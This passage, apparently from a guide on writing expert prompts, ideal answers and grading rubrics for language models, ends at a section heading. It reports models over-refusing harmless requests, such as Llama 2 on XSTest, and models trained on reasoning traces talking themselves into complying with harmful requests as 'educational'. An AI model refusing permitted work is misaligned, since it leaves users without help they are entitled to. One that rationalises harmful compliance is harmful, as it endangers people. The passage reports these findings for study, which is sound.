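Well before ChatGPT, researchers were choosing questions that a model failed on, a practice called adversarial filtering or adversarial data collection. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) used it in *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. People read a passage and wrote a statement that they hoped the model would misjudge. When they succeeded, other people checked that the model was wrong. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a public website, described in *Dynabench*, where anyone could try to fool models on four language tasks.

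Both projects were a response to tests that models mastered almost as soon as they came out. A test that people rewrite against each new model can't become outdated in the same way. But its scores are harder to compare over time, because every round has different questions, and a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another of about the same ability.

It is less certain whether such questions are also good training data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with a model to fool or in the ordinary way, then trained models on each kind. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied collection of other tests. Those models were tiny by today's standards and learned a single task from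 the data, so the result may not apply to a large model that has already had a lot of other training. It is still a reason to mix adversarial questions with ordinary requests, because people who are paid to find failures drift toward unusual questions.

### Why filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

A model can fail on a prompt because it made a mistake or because the answer key is wrong, and filtering for failures keeps both kinds of prompt. Suppose careful experts write 1,000 prompts and get 3% of the keys wrong, leaving 970 sound prompts and 30 faulty ones. A model that answers 90% of the sound prompts correctly fails on 97 of them. It also appears to fail on all 30 faulty prompts, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter keeps 127 prompts, and 30 of them, or 24%, are faulty.

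The problem gets worse as models improve, because the model fails on fewer sound prompts while the experts make mistakes at the same rate. If the model were right on only half of the sound prompts, 6% of the surviving prompts would be faulty. If it were right on 98% of them, 61% of the surviving prompts would be faulty, and most of the apparent failures would be the experts' mistakes.

Faulty prompts do more damage in training than in a test. In a test they lower the score, usually for every model. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for matching the answer key, so a wrong key trains the model to give up a correct answer.

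The simplest remedy is to check the keys again after filtering, which takes little work because only 127 prompts remain instead of 1,000. If a second expert catches 24 of the 30 faulty prompts and throws out no good ones, 6 of the remaining 103 are faulty, or about 6%.

A milder filter, which removes only the questions that no longer distinguish between models, does less harm. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, leaves out 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, the ones that seven leading models all solved in all five attempts. If two of the 70 answer keys were wrong and both questions remained, the share of wrong keys would rise only from 3% to 5%.

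### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of filtering by failure is Humanity's Last Exam, a test made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. By the time they built it, leading models were scoring more than 90% on popular tests, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in Nature. The organizers asked specialists around the world for harder questions with short, checkable answers, and offered a $500,000 prize fund.

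*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how its questions were filtered. Several leading models tried each question as soon as a contributor submitted it. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. One model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers and the organizers then cut these down to the 2,500 in the final test.

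The organizers checked the answers much less strictly than the difficulty. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and few research-level problems can be checked that fast. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those got through the difficulty filter, wrong keys would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This is only an illustration, because one question could account for several attempts, but the audits found similar or higher error rates.

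In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used AI analysis and human review to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting a fraction of a second, and chemists expect it would be a solid. This trick question might stump most chemists as well as models. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models couldn't answer.

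Phan and colleagues later ran their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which probably explains much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. A question that specialists can't agree on is a poor one for grading a model, even when they disagree because the question is unsettled rather than because the answer is wrong.

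*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covered the whole test. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models each attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. The team passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised another 1,143 and listed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up between 18% and 33% of the test.

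There is some reason for caution about these numbers, because the researchers work for Alibaba, which builds models, and they used models' answers as one sign that an answer key might be wrong. Corrections found this way will tend to favor the answers models give. Still, several groups using different methods have found far more errors than a casual user of the test would expect.

The makers of the test have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis runs each question once, without tools such as web search, and has a language model compare the answer with the key. The table shows how scores have changed since the original test came out. It includes results from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* and from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing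 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Score | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 8% | Original test, no tools | Phan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7% | Original test, with tools | Zoom |
| About August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions from the original | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond, no tools | Artificial Analysis |
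| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Original test, with tools | Anthropic |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the questions and tools differ. The first score was also low partly because o1 was one of the models used to filter the questions. But the rise is far too large to be mostly due to corrected answers or web search. Questions chosen because no leading model could answer them stopped being a serious obstacle in less than two years. Scores on the original test may not rise much further. If 15% to 18% of its answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 82% to 85%.

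On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. An author who wants to stump current models may therefore do better with an obscure fact than with a long chain of reasoning. This makes quality control harder, because a reviewer can check reasoning step by step, but only a handful of people may know an obscure fact.

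### Prompts that test for harmful compliance

Some specialists write prompts that test whether a model will help with something dangerous or illegal that it should decline. Developers hire them because general annotators often can't judge the answers. They may be alarmed by an answer about chemistry or computer security that contains only textbook material, or overlook a dull-looking one that would help someone do harm.

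Developers use these prompts much as they use other stumpers. They put some into safety training, paired with golden outputs that decline the dangerous part and offer whatever help is safe. They keep others out of training to test later whether the weakness is gone. They have to restrict access more tightly than they would for a contract question, because a collection of prompts that work is also a guide to misusing the model.

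The main risk in training on these prompts is excessive refusal. If every prompt in the set calls for a refusal, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built a test for this, *XSTest*, with 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They found that Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the safe prompts.

Even a small increase in wrong refusals affects a lot of people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and safety training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% for harmful requests and from 1% to 3% for harmless ones. In a million requests, the model then refuses 90 more harmful ones and about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if the 90 requests concern weapons that can kill thousands of people, but not if they concern minor mischief. Specialists can help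 reduce wrong refusals by also writing legitimate requests from their own field, which often touch on the same subjects as harmful ones, so that the model learns to distinguish them.

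## Writing the ideal answer

When a prompt reliably makes the model fail, an expert writes the answer it should have given. For the contract question, a good golden output is short:

> Your maximum exposure is $960,000. The contract caps your liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, which come to $480,000, and Amendment 2 doubles that cap for data breaches. This assumes your customer paid every monthly fee in full. You should send written notice of the breach within five business days.

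To write the ideal answer, the expert first does the task as they would for a paying client, then writes up the result for the person who asked. This client wants a number and a next step, so the answer gives the number first and keeps the legal analysis to one sentence. An answer for another lawyer should quote the clauses and discuss other ways to read them.

The sentence about the assumption is easy to leave out, but the documents don't support an answer of $960,000 without it. The cap depends on fees paid, and the prompt gives only the monthly fee. If the customer had missed two payments, the cap would be $400,000 before doubling and the exposure would be $800,000.

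A second expert then reads the draft closely for what it lacks and corrects it, rather than solving the problem blind to check the answer key. Mercor's advertisement for a full-time legal expert lists "missing behaviors" and "thin reasoning" among the faults to look for. The job also includes writing the golden solutions and the instructions that define a correct answer.

How much polish the answer needs depends on its use. If a model will be trained to imitate it, the tone, order and length have to be right as well as the law, because the model will learn all of them. If a judge model will only use it as a reference, a note of the figure, the amendment, the deadline and the assumption would be enough. The note should also list acceptable additions, or the judge may mark down an answer that sensibly tells the client to call its insurer. If someone will draft grading criteria from the answer,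 it needs to be complete, since a point the author forgot will probably never become a criterion. Authors often have to write without knowing how the answer will be used.

### What the training loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss. For a prompt x and an expert's answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

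Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's next token, given the prompt and the expert's preceding tokens. A token that the model gave a 99% probability adds 0.01 to the loss. A token at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 5% adds 3.0. Developers usually count only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, as Meta did for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

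The formula weights all tokens equally. Suppose the model gives "960" a probability of 5% because it favors "480", and gives "exposure" 5% because it favors "liability". Each adds 3.0 to the loss, although writing "480" would misstate the amount by $480,000 and writing "liability" would only change the wording. An equally good answer in different words gets no credit. If every lawyer on a project opens with a disclaimer, the model will learn to open with one too.

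In training, the model also predicts each word from the expert's previous words, so it gets no practice noticing and recovering from its own mistakes.

### Training on the reasoning as well

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same loss for reasoning traces, but the target text includes every reasoning step as well as the conclusion. Special markers usually separate the trace from what the user sees. In the contract example, the trace would include finding the cap, calculating twelve months of fees, searching the amendments, doubling the figure, and noticing that nothing in the prompt confirms the payments.

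A model that normally writes a reasoning trace before answering may stop doing so after fine-tuning on answers without traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this problem in four small models fine-tuned on chemistry and compares two remedies: changing which tokens count toward the loss, and having another model write the missing traces.

Experts may not be the best people to write reasoning traces. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Two models got 17% and 19% of the test problems right after training on human solutions, and both got 23% after training on a larger model's solutions. One of the two also did better after training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer than after training on the human ones.

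The researchers suggest that many of the wrong solutions were only partly flawed, and that their wording was closer to the small models' own. The explanation about wording fits the formula above, because unfamiliar phrasing adds to the loss without teaching any mathematics. It also fits their finding that human solutions became better training material after a language model paraphrased them. Correctness still mattered on a harder number puzzle, where models trained on correct traces solved 34% to 38% of the problems and models trained on wrong ones solved 16% to 21%.

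These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and there was a stronger model to copy from. No stronger model is available when the best one fails on a prompt. A sensible compromise might be for the expert to supply the steps, a model to put them into its own words, and the expert to check that the rewording hasn't changed the legal content.

A model can apply what it learns from reasoning traces to other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 66% when the solutions included traces, but only to 17% when the traces were removed. Training on traces from a simple arithmetic game raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 53%, presumably because the traces showed habits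 such as checking a result and backtracking.

However, the model followed instructions slightly more accurately and answered open-ended requests better when it was trained on the answers alone, without the traces. Training on traces also made it less safe. For example, it would reason that a harmful request was "for educational purposes" and then comply.

### How many answers are enough

In 2023 the evidence suggested that a developer needed surprisingly few ideal answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Most examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with other models' on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of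 DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time.

In further tests with a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts helped too, but simply adding more examples did not. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style and format for using that knowledge.

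For *Llama 2*, Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results from a much smaller number collected by its own vendors. It stopped collecting after 27,540 examples. It also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models.

This evidence is mostly about training a pleasant general assistant. Crowd workers can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, but a thousand well-written answers about cooking and programming would not teach a model to search a data room for Amendment 2. Even on safety, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts after training on 13 safety examples.

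Later work on reasoning supports the emphasis on quality but gives more weight to quantity. Ren and colleagues found that, with the number of training steps fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once. Training on all 20,000 eight times scored 63.3%, though that run processed eight times as many examples in each step. Training on a dataset of low-quality mathematics solutions reduced the science score from 44.1% to 38.4%. A vendor with a fixed budget should probably pay for a second reviewer before paying for more answers.

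### Can a correct answer teach a model to invent?

A correct expert answer can still set a bad example if it relies on information the model doesn't have. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that people often have such information. A model that imitates them learns to guess what is missing and then act as confidently as if it had the information. Suppose the lawyer in the contract example knew from a phone call that the customer had paid, and so didn't state that the answer assumed payment. The model has no record of the call, so it learns to give a firm figure even when it has no information about whether the fees were paid.

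John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, extended the argument to general knowledge in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. His example was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The answer "Solo" teaches a model that has already learned about the film to state what it has learned, but it teaches a model that hasn't to give a name anyway. The person writing the answer usually can't tell which is happening. Schulman's remedy was to include some answers that express uncertainty or question a premise, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to give them.

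Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the new facts slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before, roughly in proportion. Stopping the training early or removing the unfamiliar facts reduced the damage.

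The distribution of unfamiliar facts also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to control exactly what a model knew. When every fact of one kind in the fine-tuning data, such as people's universities, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a small amount of such data did marked harm, though mixing in known facts of the same kind reduced it. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training undid much of the damage. These results suggest that a batch of ideal answers on a single obscure subject is riskier than the same answers scattered through a larger collection.

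*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation that models pick up a habit of guessing. The researchers taught models the countries of imaginary places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. All of these facts were new, so if the models were learning to guess, both kinds should have reduced accuracy equally. But a million city-like names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while a million codes cut it by at most 4. The researchers concluded that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

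They also tested a remedy, self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment, which used real facts, self-distillation reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't settle Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman was also worried about questions the model never could answer, where the honest response is that it doesn't know. Both effects may be real. Either way, an author can lower the risk by putting the necessary facts in the prompt's documents and stating any assumption the documents don't support.

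### Imitation and reinforcement learning on new tasks

A developer buys golden outputs hoping that the model will improve on contracts no expert has written about. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well imitation and reinforcement learning carry over when a task's rules change. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

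| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. Imitation was still useful, because a round of it beforehand made the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

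Several researchers argue in reply that the comparison was unfair to imitation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes imitation's poor generalization to narrow training data rather than the loss function. Ren and colleagues attribute it to short training, because in their experiments scores outside mathematics often fell at first and then rose above their starting level.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning usually gets far more data than imitation. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while imitation used one correct solution. To match the amounts, they increased the imitation data to about 138,000 solutions, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. Imitation then did about as well as reinforcement learning on other kinds of reasoning,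 and slightly better when the solutions came from a suitable mixture of models.

That result is less encouraging for expert-written answers than it sounds. Models wrote all the solutions, and 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the model trained on them was partly copying what reinforcement learning had found. Experts could not supply data on this scale, because at four hours per answer and $80 an hour, 138,000 golden outputs would cost about $44 million.

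Ideal answers are easier to justify for prompts that the model never gets right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* notes that reinforcement learning that starts without strong examples often stalls in difficult domains where imitation does well. A few hundred expert answers might be enough for the model to succeed occasionally, and after that most of the training data can come from its own attempts.

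### When the model writes better than the expert

A model trained to imitate an expert's answers is limited by the expert's skill, because the loss rises when the model shifts probability from the expert's answer to a better one. Meta ran into this limit in 2023. Its researchers compared 180 of the human-written answers for Llama 2 with the model's own, found that the model's were often just as good, and decided to put more of their annotators' effort into comparing answers.

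*HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, grades answers against criteria that physicians wrote. When physicians wrote ideal answers without AI, their answers scored below the models' answers. Other physicians, who could start from models' answers, improved on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models.

This doesn't show that the models were better doctors. Physicians rarely write long replies to strangers in a chat window, and a grading scheme with many criteria favors a long, thorough answer over the brief one a busy doctor would give. But a golden output is meant to be a long, thorough answer, so the result still counts against paying physicians to write them from scratch. Models have improved a lot since April 2025, and the gap has probably widened.

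Experts can also correct a model's draft instead of writing the answer themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant their own usual standard, and changed only about 8% of the content. They did not report saving much time, because they still had to check everything. The study had only three reviewers, whose average ratings ranged from 4.28 to 5.31, so it is weak evidence about physicians in general.

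Corrections can also show what models tend to get wrong. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at notes drafted by software that listens to a patient's visit. When clinicians replaced text in these notes, they added hedges such as "possible" or "likely" more often than they removed them. A specialist may be worth paying just to judge how uncertain a diagnosis is, even if the model writes better prose.

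Editing has another advantage if the draft came from the model being trained. Most of the draft's tokens already have a high probability and add little to the loss, so the expert's changes account for much of what the model learns. But a lawyer who starts from a fluent draft giving $480,000 might tidy the wording and never open Amendment 2, so here too the expert should solve the problem first.

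## Writing the grading rubric

To turn the golden output into a rubric, the expert can start by marking every statement in it that is essential to the client. The expert then adds the mistakes the model made during prompt testing and assigns points to each item.

### Rules for a good criterion

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules that Scale AI gave to lawyers and finance professionals writing rubrics for a large test. Each criterion must be correct, cover only one thing, contain everything a grader needs, and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. The criteria must not overlap, and together they should cover everything in a perfect answer. The table shows some bad criteria for the contract question and how to fix them.

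| Rule | Bad | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per line | Applies Amendment 2 and advises written notice | Two criteria, one for each |
| No outside knowledge needed | Gives the correct maximum exposure | Gives $960,000 as the maximum exposure |
| Explicit about what the answer must state | Shows awareness of the payment issue | States that the figure assumes all fees were paid |
| No overlap | One line for giving $960,000 and another for giving twice the original cap | One line for giving $960,000 |
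| Points in line with consequences | +8 for using headings, +2 for advising written notice | Nothing for headings, +6 for the notice |

If one rubric line contains two claims, the grader has no good option when an answer makes only one of them. In a sample rubric from PRBench on bank liquidity, one 10-point criterion requires an answer to state all four steps of a plan, so an answer with three earns nothing on that line. But splitting claims into separate lines can go too far. "Written notice within five business days" contains both a form and a deadline, and neither deserves points by itself, because a phone call made on time or a letter sent three weeks late would not satisfy the contract.

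Graders may not know any law, and they may not even see the question. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test of work in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, gives the judge model only the answer and one criterion at a time. One reviewer sent back a physics rubric because several criteria used symbols that only earlier criteria had defined. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, although the people who wrote them had doctorates, MBAs or similar experience.

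The choice of verb also matters. One ProfBench criterion required the answer to define a quantity with a certain formula. An answer used the formula in a calculation without presenting it as a definition. The human grader marked the criterion as not met, while the judge model marked it as met. Both readings are reasonable, and writing either "uses" or "states separately" in the criterion could have prevented the disagreement.

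A clear criterion can still be wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a criterion described the formation of an ylide, a reactive phosphorus compound, as a substitution reaction. The judge model refused to give credit, which they count as the judge's error. But the judge's reason matches textbook chemistry, in which the substitution makes a salt and a strong base then removes a proton from the salt to make the ylide. A knowledgeable grader might have worked around the mistake if the criterion had been vague, but following a precise criterion repeats the mistake for every answer.

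Overlap between criteria is hard to avoid because experts like to approach an important point from several directions. One PRBench task comes from a New Hampshire lawyer whose client faces a wiretapping charge for recording a police officer. Three criteria, worth 8 points each, cover the argument that the officer could not reasonably expect privacy, with small differences about the house and the driveway. An answer that argues this well could earn 24 points for it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians checked for such overlap. When one criterion caused or included another, they merged the two or divided them differently so that no medical claim counted twice.

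PRBench assigned points by first choosing one of six levels and then a number within it. A critically important criterion is worth 8 to 10 points and covers something the answer would fail without. Important criteria are worth 4 to 7 points and slightly important ones 1 to 3, and three negative levels mirror these. The levels prevent one lawyer's 5 from meaning the same as another's 9, but they don't explain why a criterion is critical. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's HealthBench because people set its weights without giving a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. ProfBench required a short written justification for every criterion, which at least gives a reviewer something to disagree with.

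### The rubric for the contract question

| | Criterion | Points | PRBench level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Applies Amendment 2 | +8 | Critically important |
| C2 | Gives $960,000 as the maximum exposure | +8 | Critically important |
| C3 | Advises written notice within five business days | +6 | Important |
| C4 | States that the figure assumes all fees were paid | +3 | Slightly important |
| C5 | Gives $480,000 as the exposure | −8 | Critically detrimental |
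| C6 | Cites a clause that is not in the documents | −5 | Detrimental |

The author should first grade the golden output, which should earn all 25 available points and no penalties. This quickly exposes bad wording. For example, the golden output mentions $480,000 as a step toward $960,000, so it would lose 8 points if C5 penalized any mention of $480,000.

C1 and C2 are similar, but an answer can meet either one alone. A model that adds up all 15 months of fees and then doubles them has applied the amendment but still gets the wrong figure. C5 makes an answer of $480,000 score lower than an answer with no figure. Both miss the 8 points for C2, but the $480,000 answer loses 8 more. The extra penalty is sensible because a client may act on a wrong figure but will ask again if the answer gives none.

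These three criteria still all depend on finding the amendment, so a model that misses it but does everything else right scores 1 point out of 25. This is too harsh by the standard of PRBench, which forbids penalizing the same mistake twice. The penalty is easier to defend here because the author wrote the prompt to test whether the model would catch the amendment, but the author should choose such a heavy penalty knowingly. Another lawyer might raise C3 to 8, since a client who misses the deadline will have breached the contract.

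C6 breaks the rule about outside knowledge. A grader can't tell whether a clause exists without seeing the contract, so the vendor has to either supply the documents with the rubric or list the real clauses in the criterion.

### Penalties and gates

Penalties are worth writing because models make the mistakes that experts anticipate. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results against HealthBench's rubrics. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. When a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

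A penalty should describe the fault, so that "met" means the fault is present. If C6 read "Does not cite an invented clause" and still carried −5 points, every answer that cited no invented clause would lose 5 points. The rubric writer also has to be sure that the penalized behavior is a fault. The PRBench rubric on wiretapping classes mentions of pretrial motions or defenses, such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial, as critically detrimental. Those may be distractions in this case, but another criminal lawyer might think a brief mention sensible.

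With ordinary penalties, an answer can make up for a serious error by doing well elsewhere. An answer that meets C1 to C4 but invents a clause keeps 20 of its 25 points. A gate prevents this by setting the whole score to zero if the answer contains a specified error or lacks a required element. If the client intends to put the answer before a court, C6 should probably be a gate, because an invented citation could discredit the rest of the answer. For a first estimate over the phone, a 5-point penalty is enough.

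Gates also make grading mistakes more damaging. If a judge model wrongly flags an invented clause in one good answer out of 20, that answer loses its entire score under a gate instead of a fifth of it. In reinforcement learning, if every attempt fails a gate, they all score zero and the model gets no signal from the prompt. An author should therefore use few gates, and only for faults that a grader can identify with little doubt.

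A different kind of cutoff applies to the number of criteria an answer meets. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. Credit then rises evenly from about 5% for 10 criteria to 100% for all 30. This prevents a model from scoring well by getting a few scattered points right. A dangerous answer can still score well, because all 30 criteria count equally and an answer can meet 25 of them while recommending a harmful dose. Zheng and colleagues leave explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

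### Building HealthBench and PRBench

A lawyer could write the six-line contract rubric in about an hour. HealthBench and PRBench show what rubric writing involves when hundreds of people do it.

| | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 262 physicians | 182 legal and finance professionals |
| Tasks | 5,000 conversations | 600 in finance, 500 in law |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 |
| Median criteria per task | 11 | 16 in finance, 17 in law |
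| Points per criterion | −10 to +10 | −10 to +10 |

HealthBench's physicians had worked in a total of 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Language models generated most of the conversations, and the physicians wrote criteria specific to each one. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for telling a patient who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to double the next dose.

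HealthBench also has 34 shared criteria for recurring situations, such as emergencies and questions that lack important details. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes these as behaviors on which the panel of physicians strongly agreed. Physicians agree less on whether a particular answer meets the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined about 61,000 judgments under the shared criteria and found that physicians split in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most about whether a model should have asked for more information (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about hedging (19.2%).

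Some of this disagreement comes from the conversations. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. An author can therefore make a rubric more consistent by adding the missing facts to the prompt, but the improvement would probably be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. If the prompt is meant to test whether the model notices missing information, the author has to leave it out.

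Scale AI focused more of PRBench's quality control on the rubrics. The legal authors had law degrees, and the finance authors had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. After an author wrote a task and its rubric, another expert in the field edited both, and an automated check looked for broken rules. Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a reason. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

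That result is good for single criteria but less impressive for whole rubrics. At that rate, experts would dispute nearly 1,200 of the 19,356 criteria. If the disputed criteria were spread at random, about two-thirds of the rubrics with 17 criteria would contain at least one. The expert was also reading a finished list, which makes a bad criterion easier to notice than a missing one.

Another way to check a rubric is to compare it with published professional standards. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) does this for HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. Of 985 clinical criteria, medical guidelines supported 881, did not cover 67 and contradicted 28. For the remaining 9, the guidelines reported a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus. A language model did most of the comparing, with manual checks. The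 28 contradicted criteria deserve a second look, although the physicians who wrote them may still be right, because guidelines go out of date and differ between countries.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

Suppose a model answers the contract question with a six-page memo that gives the $960,000 figure on page five, after long discussions of insurance, arbitration and data protection law. The memo meets C1 to C4 and gets full marks, but no client would be happy with it. Its parts are out of proportion, and a rubric that checks each part separately will miss this because proportion depends on how the parts relate to each other.

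Judgment and persuasion are hard to capture in a list of criteria for the same reason. A good adviser may mention only 2 of 20 risks because the other 18 would distract the client, and a persuasive letter may work because of the order in which it makes its concessions. The rubric's author can add stand-in criteria, such as requiring the figure to appear in the first two sentences. These help with the failure the author had in mind, but they sometimes penalize a good answer that solves the problem another way.

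Test makers often avoid this difficulty by leaving such work out. Only 3.0% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, and most of those are about formatting, such as rounding to one decimal place. Wang and colleagues considered creativity too subjective to measure, so they asked authors for prompts that don't require it. Such work is therefore missing from the tasks as well as the criteria, and a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a negotiation or an original deal.

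Teachers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* traces rubrics to educational measurement, where holistic grading gives one overall judgment and analytic grading scores each quality separately. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that the two often conflict. A teacher may find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or notice an important flaw that no criterion covers. Sadler thought that adding criteria wouldn't solve the problem, because some of what matters becomes apparent only in a particular piece of work.

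Longer lists of criteria can even make proportion worse, because they favor thorough answers over brief ones, as HealthBench does. When physicians answered a sample of ClinConsensus cases themselves, their answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average, as judged by other physicians. They may have missed some points by mistake, especially since most of the physicians in the study were still residents, but they may have left out others on purpose.

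One remedy is to add a holistic criterion, such as 5 points if a senior lawyer would send the answer unchanged. This gives some credit for qualities the author couldn't list. The criterion should carry few points, though, because it relies on the kind of vague judgment the rubric was supposed to replace.

### Deciding when a model should hedge, refer or refuse

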